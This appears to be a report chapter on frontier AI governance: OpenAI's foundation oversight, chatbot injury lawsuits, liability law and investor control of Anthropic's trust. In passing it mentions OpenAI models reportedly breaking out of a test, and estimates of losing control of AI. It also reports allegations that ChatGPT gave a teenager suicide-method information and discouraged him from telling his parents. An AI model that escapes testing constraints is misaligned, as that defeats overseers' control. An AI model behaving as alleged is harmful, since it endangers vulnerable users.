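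In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, and put them on both its own board and the OpenAI company's board. It praised their experience of combining innovation with disciplined governance. Not For Private Gain noted that each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI. Most directors on the OpenAI company's board must be independent, but that board decides who counts as independent.

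The SSC also has limited time, because its members are part-time directors overseeing a company that releases models every few months and tests others internally. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired grantmaking staff. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

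Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never supposed to do itself. His answer is still hard to reconcile with an agreement that puts a Foundation committee in charge of overseeing safety. The lack of visible staff is also partly the Foundation's own choice, because the memorandum requires the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board settle disagreements about what is reasonable. Private arrangements may exist, but without them the committee would depend on the company's employees for most of what it knows.

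Outsiders cannot establish exactly what the committee controls, because OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Neither attorney general's agreement with OpenAI defines "safety and security". The committee can halt a release, but its power over training and internal testing is less clear. It is not publicly known whether the committee received any warning before OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026.

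When the restructuring took effect, OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The claim has some basis, since no other leading developer has agreed to a charity's veto over releases and regular meetings with state officials about its mission. But it only compares OpenAI with its competitors, and OpenAI's earlier structure gave the charity more control.

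### The one-year deadlines

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. California's wording calls for a "current" director, which might have meant someone already on the board in 2025, but the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. It also notes that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

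Christiano is a more independent choice than the deadline required. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded an alignment research group, and has since worked on testing models for the US government. The Foundation argued in its announcement that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the problem.

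His appointment gives the SSC expertise it can use immediately. It does not solve the shortage of time, because he remains a government adviser. In that role, he must stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

It is less clear whether OpenAI met the other deadline. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission "at least annually". The memorandum gives no date, but the most natural reading is that the first report was due by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found no report in early September, and there was no sign of one by early December. The campaign had asked OpenAI to explain in the report when and how the SSC had delayed models, what staff the committee had, and whether the Foundation would keep its powers if the company sold shares to the public.

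## Lawsuits and the unsettled law of AI liability

California and Delaware had power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, but liability law applies to every developer, whatever its legal form. People who believe an AI system injured them can sue its developer without new legislation, and can use the court's powers to obtain the company's internal documents. Whether the company has to pay depends on doctrines that judges developed for cars, drugs and careless drivers. American courts have only begun to decide how those doctrines apply to AI.

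### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most claims over injuries from AI rest on negligence or product liability, which are mainly matters of state law.

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Courts sometimes judge reasonableness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, a company fails to take reasonable care if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. For example, if a $1 million safeguard would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million, so a company that omits the safeguard has failed to take reasonable care.

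Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, however careful the company was. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second way helps people who sue AI companies, because the companies hold most of the evidence about their designs.

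Strict liability applies to products, however, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not strictly liable to readers who relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. A chatbot's advice resembles the guide's text, but a chatbot is also software that a company designs, tests and can quickly change. Some plaintiffs accept that a chatbot is a service and base their claims on that. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over legal help that ChatGPT gave to someone without a lawyer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes the case as treating OpenAI like a provider of professional services.

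Two federal protections could defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves all this. The First Amendment limits liability for speech, and companies argue that it covers a chatbot's output. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. AI companies are likely to invoke Section 230, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026), but it covers information that somebody else provides, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies. Plaintiffs try to avoid both protections by suing over a chatbot's design instead of its words, an approach that has had some success against social media companies.

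### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, Character Technologies, which is not a frontier developer. She also sued its founders and Google, because the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and later returned there.

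In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it, such as its lack of age checks, rather than from ideas expressed in it. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive a chatbot's words, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that those words were speech.

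The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, attacks nearly every part of this ruling. He considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, and he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses. He also argues that the government cannot force apps to check users' ages, so the lack of such checks cannot be a defect. This argument weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. His objection to separating design from expression is serious for features such as a chatbot's affectionate manner, but weaker for features such as alerts to parents, which a company could add without changing what the chatbot writes.

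Conway's treatment of Google matters more to frontier developers. She allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Goldman fears this reasoning could make a company that licenses its model to other businesses strictly liable for whatever they build with it. Conway also found it plausible that Google knew of the danger, because its employees had warned in 2021, before the founders left, that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Such warnings can therefore be used as evidence against a company years later, which gives managers a reason to take them seriously but also to discourage staff from writing them down.

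No trial tested these rulings. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case while giving the parties 90 days to finalise the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants settled four other cases at the same time. A company may settle a case it expects to win. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that defendants can have to disclose a lot about their design decisions and risk assessments long before trial, and that unpredictable jury awards push them towards a settlement.

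Character.AI had already added warnings and controls for younger users after Garcia sued, and in late 2025 it said it would ban under-18s from "open-ended" conversations with its chatbots, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. Open-ended conversation is the company's main product, so turning away a group of users is a real sacrifice. The lawsuits probably contributed a great deal, but the company faced other pressures too. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, and the day before the company announced its ban, senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off such chatbots.

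### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself in April after months of confiding in ChatGPT. They allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling them how he felt. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair business practices.

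Much of the family's case concerns OpenAI's choices about safeguards. They say that its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI could block conversations and did so for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to for self-harm. If a jury accepts this, the family will not need to show that a safer design was technically possible, because OpenAI already had one.

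OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had bypassed its safeguards and violated its terms of use. Causation is difficult to prove in any suicide case because courts have traditionally regarded the person's own act as the cause of death. Plaintiffs can answer that a developer is not excused when the harm is one its safeguards exist to prevent.

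On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards. A week later it announced parental controls, which it launched at the end of September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can restrict its hours and features, and may receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The speed suggests that the lawsuit and the publicity around it at least sped up OpenAI's work, though some of it must already have been under way. The controls cost the company little, and they help only families that turn them on. In October Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and would now relax the limits for adults. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT, but said few people still chose it.

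The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve suits against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Six months later, the judge now in charge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December he was overseeing 33 cases. He has yet to settle a central question, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

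No US court appears to have reached a final judgment on whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a death. The cases have produced settlements, procedural orders and rulings on what plaintiffs may try to prove.

### When a user harms someone else

Many of the worst dangers of frontier AI would involve a user harming other people, such as a terrorist who gets a model's help with a weapon. The victims would never have used the model or agreed to its terms. Courts have started to see smaller cases of this kind.

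In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. It was the first case to connect a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the claims in a related case. OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

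American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from a third party's crime, but there are exceptions. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. An AI company that monitors conversations for threats somewhat resembles the therapist, although it has hundreds of millions of users and may mistake fiction for real intent. If the duty covered only threats a company knew about, it could also discourage monitoring, unless courts held companies responsible for threats that a careful company would have found.

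Courts can act faster when a victim can identify a specific threat. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order bound OpenAI immediately but required little of the company, which had already suspended the account.

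### States sue over safety claims

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes a ten-count consumer-protection case that seeks to make Altman personally liable. A state suing over misleading claims usually has an easier task than a bereaved family, because it can win penalties by proving deception without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The case moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

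Later that month Uthmeier asked the court for an order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. By early December there was no sign that the court had granted it.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share the same outside lawyers and accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. One of the states' examples is OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to put more computing power into safety research. When safety staff resigned over computing power in 2024, the company faced only embarrassment, but the states are now seeking a legal penalty for the broken pledge. Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous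 agents.

### Why pirated books cost Anthropic $1.5 billion

The largest known payment by a frontier developer in a lawsuit about AI came from a copyright case, not an injury case. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying books to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which is copying the law permits without the owner's consent. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a library from more than seven million pirated copies.

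That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about three months before the trial was due to start. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

Copyright law made it easy to calculate what Anthropic stood to lose. An owner who has registered a work in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for it without proving financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, so a jury that found against Anthropic would have had to award at least $360 million and could in theory have awarded $72 billion. The settlement paid about $3,000 a book, four times the minimum. Lawyers could identify the victims by comparing lists of pirated files with copyright records.

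The Raines have none of these advantages. They must persuade a court that ChatGPT is a product or that OpenAI owed Adam a duty, and then prove what caused his death. A jury will also have to set the damages. Even in the book case, Anthropic paid only where the law was fairly clear, and it won on the newer question of whether training was lawful.

Besides paying, Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become less keen on pirated books for legal reasons and spent millions of dollars buying and scanning printed ones. It began doing so before the authors sued. This is unusually good evidence of deterrence, which normally leaves no trace, because internal documents recorded the motive. The threat of liability changed how Anthropic obtained its books, but not how quickly it built models.

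### A catastrophe larger than the company

Liability can't fully deter a harm that costs more than the company is worth. Suppose an unreleased model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion.

Now suppose that $3 billion of extra testing would remove the risk. Under Hand's formula, a company that refuses to pay for it is negligent, because $3 billion is less than the expected harm of $10 billion. But its shareholders would be spending $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so they would do better financially if the company released the model without the testing and risked bankruptcy. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Uncertain law makes the problem worse, because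 if the company has only an even chance of losing in court, the shareholders' expected loss falls to $500 million.

The calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. Executives would live through the catastrophe too, and would lose their reputations and perhaps their freedom. A safeguard against disaster may also prevent smaller accidents that the company could afford to pay for, which makes the safeguard worth more to shareholders. These reasons narrow the gap but may not close it.

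Insurance normally helps with losses too large for one company, since insurers can charge more for dangerous conduct and refuse the worst risks. Anthropic has warned investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites this warning as evidence against the company.

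### Proposals for stronger liability

Some legal scholars would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI work, as courts already do for blasting with explosives. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness in a field with no agreed standard of care. Companies object that they would pay for every accident while the public enjoyed most of the benefits, which might keep useful products from being developed. Goldman, writing about Garcia, says one possible outcome is that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but the large settlements so far have not come close to doing that. A more basic limitation is that strict liability doesn't increase the amount a company is able to pay, so the $1 trillion developer would still ignore nine-tenths of the risk.

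The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident reveals that a company had run an uninsurable risk. In the example above, the company ignores $9 billion of expected harm. If the same recklessness also had a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident, a $90 billion punitive award after that accident would add the missing $9 billion to the company's expected costs, and the company could pay it because it would still exist.

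Weil's proposal conflicts with the limits that American constitutional law places on punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. An accident that caused $100 million of damage would therefore usually support less than $1 billion in punitive damages. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. The proposal directly addresses the problem of limited assets, but it would probably need new legislation, and even then it might not survive a constitutional challenge.

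The AI LEAD Act, a more modest proposal that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective designs or missing warnings. It would settle whether AI systems are products, which lawyers have argued over in Garcia and Raine. Opponents in the technology industry say the bill would invite speculative suits that start-ups, unlike large companies, could not absorb. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January.

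The European Union has gone further on product liability but abandoned a proposal to make fault-based claims easier. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove a company's carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Industry groups had called the directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, objected to the withdrawal, saying that victims would face different rules in each country.

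The EU's revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a European family in the Raines' position would avoid the first legal obstacle the Raines faced. But only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses, so a business whose systems an AI agent broke into would have to rely on other law.

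### Suits to stop the race and to stop a slowdown

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported. They want an injunction instead of damages. An injunction can prevent harm before it happens, and its force doesn't depend on how much the company could pay.

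The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and, largely, on the companies' own statements. Their complaint cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and similar warnings from Altman and Musk. They argue that developers who believe this, and who admit they cannot reliably control their systems, are acting unfairly towards the public by continuing.

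The plaintiffs face considerable obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must have personally lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court has counted staff time that an organisation diverted to fighting the disputed practice. A state judge may also hesitate to halt a national industry under a statute that people mostly use against misleading advertisements and unfair charges. If the suit succeeded because of executives' warnings, other executives would learn to stop giving them.

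In a suit from September, four chatbot subscribers instead accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business of breaking the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by agreeing to slow down. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion* reports that Amodei had publicly called for "industry-wide coordination" and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly said they agreed. The subscribers say that governments, rather than competitors acting together, should make binding safety rules.

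Public statements of support are weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a court will want evidence that the companies committed themselves to something. But a real agreement would be legally risky even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court said Congress had already chosen competition, and a trade group could not replace that choice with its own view of what was safe.

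The two suits leave a company little room to act on its own warnings. It can slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed a model in November 2026. Antitrust law does not forbid this, because an independent decision is not an agreement, but the company's competitors can still keep going.

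## Investors and shareholders

Frontier AI developers have raised hundreds of billions of dollars because their revenue did not cover the cost of training models and building data centres. Investors could have made this funding conditional on caution, but they have rarely asked developers to be cautious. At several of the largest developers, the founders hold enough votes to refuse such requests.

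### What investors can do

An investor who thinks a company is reckless can refuse to invest or offer less for its shares, which makes its next round of funding more expensive. A large investor in a private company can also negotiate a board seat or a right to approve major decisions. In a listed company, shareholders elect directors and can put proposals to the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass.

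Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Delaware courts have recognised this claim since the Caremark case of 1996, but it is very hard to win. The plaintiff must show that directors acted in bad faith, either by having no system for monitoring a central risk or by ignoring the warnings such a system produced. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar claim over Boeing's two 737 MAX crashes ended in a $237.5 million settlement in 2021.

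A frontier developer's directors could face such a claim if they never asked about dangerous capabilities. They would be much safer if they read the reports and decided to take the risk, because courts leave lawful business risks to directors. Any damages would go to the company, not to the people it had harmed.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. If the PBC is listed, Delaware law requires them to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $20 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public cannot sue on this ground, even if the company endangers them.

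Investors can also use disclosure rules to hold a company accountable. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the material risks in a prospectus. If the prospectus is false or misleading, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

### Why investors have little reason to ask for caution

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their stake, however large the disaster. Suppose a fund has $100 million in a developer. Releasing a model early would raise the value of that stake by 10 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company and costs the public $1 trillion. The fund's expected gain is $9.9 million and its expected loss is $1 million, so it benefits on average from an early release. The expected cost to the public is $10 billion, and a disaster ten times worse would increase that cost without changing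 the fund's calculation.

Many of the largest shareholders are diversified funds that hold shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If one of these companies slows down and loses customers to another, the fund loses little. That makes the fund more tolerant of caution, but it also gives the fund little reason to spend money making one company safer while the others continue as before.

Diversification also gives funds a reason for caution that the simple example leaves out. A disaster that cut the whole stock market by a tenth would cost a fund with $1 trillion in shares $100 billion, far more than it could gain from one early release. Supporters of "universal ownership" argue that such funds should therefore police risks to the whole economy. But clients judge fund managers against other managers, who would suffer the same fall, so managers have less reason to prevent one. A fund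 that closely supervised AI companies would also pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

### Valuations kept rising

The known valuations of developers involved in safety controversies rose, although the controversies might have lowered share prices if investors had feared that poor safety would be expensive.

| Company and controversy | Last valuation before | Next valuation after |
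|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: board crisis, November 2023 | $86 billion | $86 billion, when the halted share sale resumed |
| OpenAI: safety resignations, May 2024 | $86 billion | $157 billion, October 2024 |
| OpenAI: Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | $300 billion | $500 billion, October 2025 |
| Anthropic: weaker safety policy, February 2026, and withheld Mythos model, April 2026 | $380 billion | $965 billion, by June 2026 |

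Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first safety framework in September 2023, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The $380 billion figure appears in Nolan (2026), *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, and the $965 billion figure appears in the title of *Meet the Father of Claude*, an article by the investment firm Inter Capital.

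These figures cannot isolate what investors thought about safety, because revenue was growing so fast that it could have hidden a large penalty. Between two valuations, for example, Anthropic both dropped a promise to pause and held back a model it considered dangerous, so the higher second valuation could be a reward for either decision or for neither. The figures do show that no controversy cut off a company's funding.

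Investors have reacted strongly to one safety dispute, in which they opposed the company's directors. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and others backed his return, and Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board.

### Shareholder votes on AI risk

Some shareholders asked for more caution. Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, and its allies proposed that technology companies report on the risk that their generative AI would spread misinformation. The proposal won about 21 per cent of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 17 per cent at Meta and 18 per cent at Alphabet in mid-2024. At Amazon, a proposal for a board committee on AI won just under 10 per cent. The AI proposal that won the most support at these companies in that period asked Microsoft to report on where it got its training data, and received about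 36 per cent in December 2024. None of these proposals would have delayed a model, and none was mainly about catastrophic risk.

Founders' extra votes made the proposals at Meta and Alphabet almost certain to fail. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 per cent of Meta but controls about 61 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin similarly control about 51 per cent of the votes at Alphabet. If Zuckerberg voted against the misinformation proposal, the 17 per cent it received was more than two-fifths of the votes he did not control. If Page and Brin also voted against the proposal at Alphabet, it received more than a third of the remaining votes. Companies usually publish only the total, so readers cannot see this level of support. In June 2026 a group of pension funds and other investors began work on guidance for reporting results by class of share,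 according to Professional Pensions' *Pension schemes form working group to tackle dual-class share disclosure* (2026).

But founders' votes only partly explain these results. Microsoft has no controlling founder, yet shareholders still cast nearly four-fifths of their votes against the proposed misinformation report. At Amazon, where Jeff Bezos held less than a tenth of the shares, the proposal for an AI committee won a smaller share of the vote than any Meta or Alphabet proposal mentioned here.

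Other investors have tried persuasion. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, published its expectations for responsible AI in 2023 and asked boards to take responsibility for the subject. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked every developer for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer announced a pause in response. There is no well-documented case of investors making a frontier developer delay or cancel a model to protect public safety.

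### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem by giving control of its board to people who would not profit from its shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no claim on profits. Under the original plan, the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

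The trust can now elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has had the right to elect a majority only since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. It lost its majority in practice in May, when one of its four directors resigned, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

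Trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. They must notify the board's nominating committee before an appointment, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. An ordinary listed company must have an independent nominating committee, so its president could not serve on it. Anthropic is exempt because of the trust's power over the board, as Reuters explained in *Who controls powerful AI?*, carried by KSL. The trust was meant to make directors more independent, but the exemption removes one of the usual protections of their independence. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

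The trustees' power over individual models is less clear. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so trustees could object through the directors they elected. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can also block major decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, because its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

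The trust reportedly influenced the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic's executives gave their own reasons for caution, so it is unclear whether the trustees changed management's mind. The same uncertainty applies to the delays that OpenAI's committee requested.

### Who can remove the trustees' power

Anthropic's founders did not want the trustees to be beyond challenge, so they allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. An earlier version of the company's charter gave them two ways to do this, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries. One depended on the founders' shares. The other required 85 per cent of the voting power, so any group with more than 15 per cent could block a change made that way.

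It is unclear whether that rule still exists. In October 2026, loops found that the charter no longer let other shareholders override the trust. Any such power was presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration document that Anthropic filed later that month and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

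The listing also changed how votes are divided. Anthropic gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9 per cent. If an 85 per cent rule still applied and counted votes in this way, the founders could block any attempt to remove the trust. To remove it themselves, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes, some of which they already hold. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google hold 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but in Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters, so they could do little to help or block a removal.

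The founders' share expires once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. Until then, outside investors have almost no way to remove the trustees, and the founders have a good deal of influence over whether the trust survives.

### Should investors be able to overrule a safety board?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that investors should have this power. They call people such as the LTBT's trustees "mission guardians", because they decide how much profit a company gives up for a cause. Fried and Reiter worry that guardians whom investors cannot remove will go too far, hurting the company and damaging their own cause, whereas critics usually worry that guardians will be too weak.

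Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission and largely chose its own members. In 2021 the board decided to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion and that Unilever lost more than a fifth of its market value over six months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, the opposite of what the board had wanted. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

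Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he stayed. They prefer Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Fried expects this "kill switch" to work mostly without being used, because trustees who know investors can remove them will back down before a dispute becomes too expensive. He expects they can still push the company towards caution when the cost is moderate.

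An obvious objection is that the override would disable the trust just when the public needed it. Investors have no reason to remove trustees who ask for a cheap precaution, but they would want to remove trustees who refused to release a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which is the kind of decision the trust exists to make. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter concede part of this, saying that the override may make guardians less effective on safety.

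Their evidence that strong guardians are dangerous is also thin. They have three examples, and one of them, Anthropic's trust, has not yet faced an open conflict. Unilever's shares fell for reasons besides the boycott, including an unpopular attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022. At OpenAI, the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. A formal right for investors to remove directors would not have weakened that threat, and might only have ended the crisis sooner with the same result.

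Fried and Reiter argue more persuasively that a guardian needs some check, since trustees can be mistaken, captured or incompetent. A very high threshold is a reasonable compromise because it requires many holders to agree. But if Mowshowitz is right about the new structure, founders and employees now hold that check instead of investors. Their counterparts at OpenAI overcame its board in 2023. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which weakens their financial motive to overrule the trust but not an executive's ordinary wish to run the company without interference.

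### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic disclosed this structure when it offered shares to the public. On the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company described its duties as a PBC, called its governance "novel" and explained that the trust would choose most of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that buyers of Class A shares were also told they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

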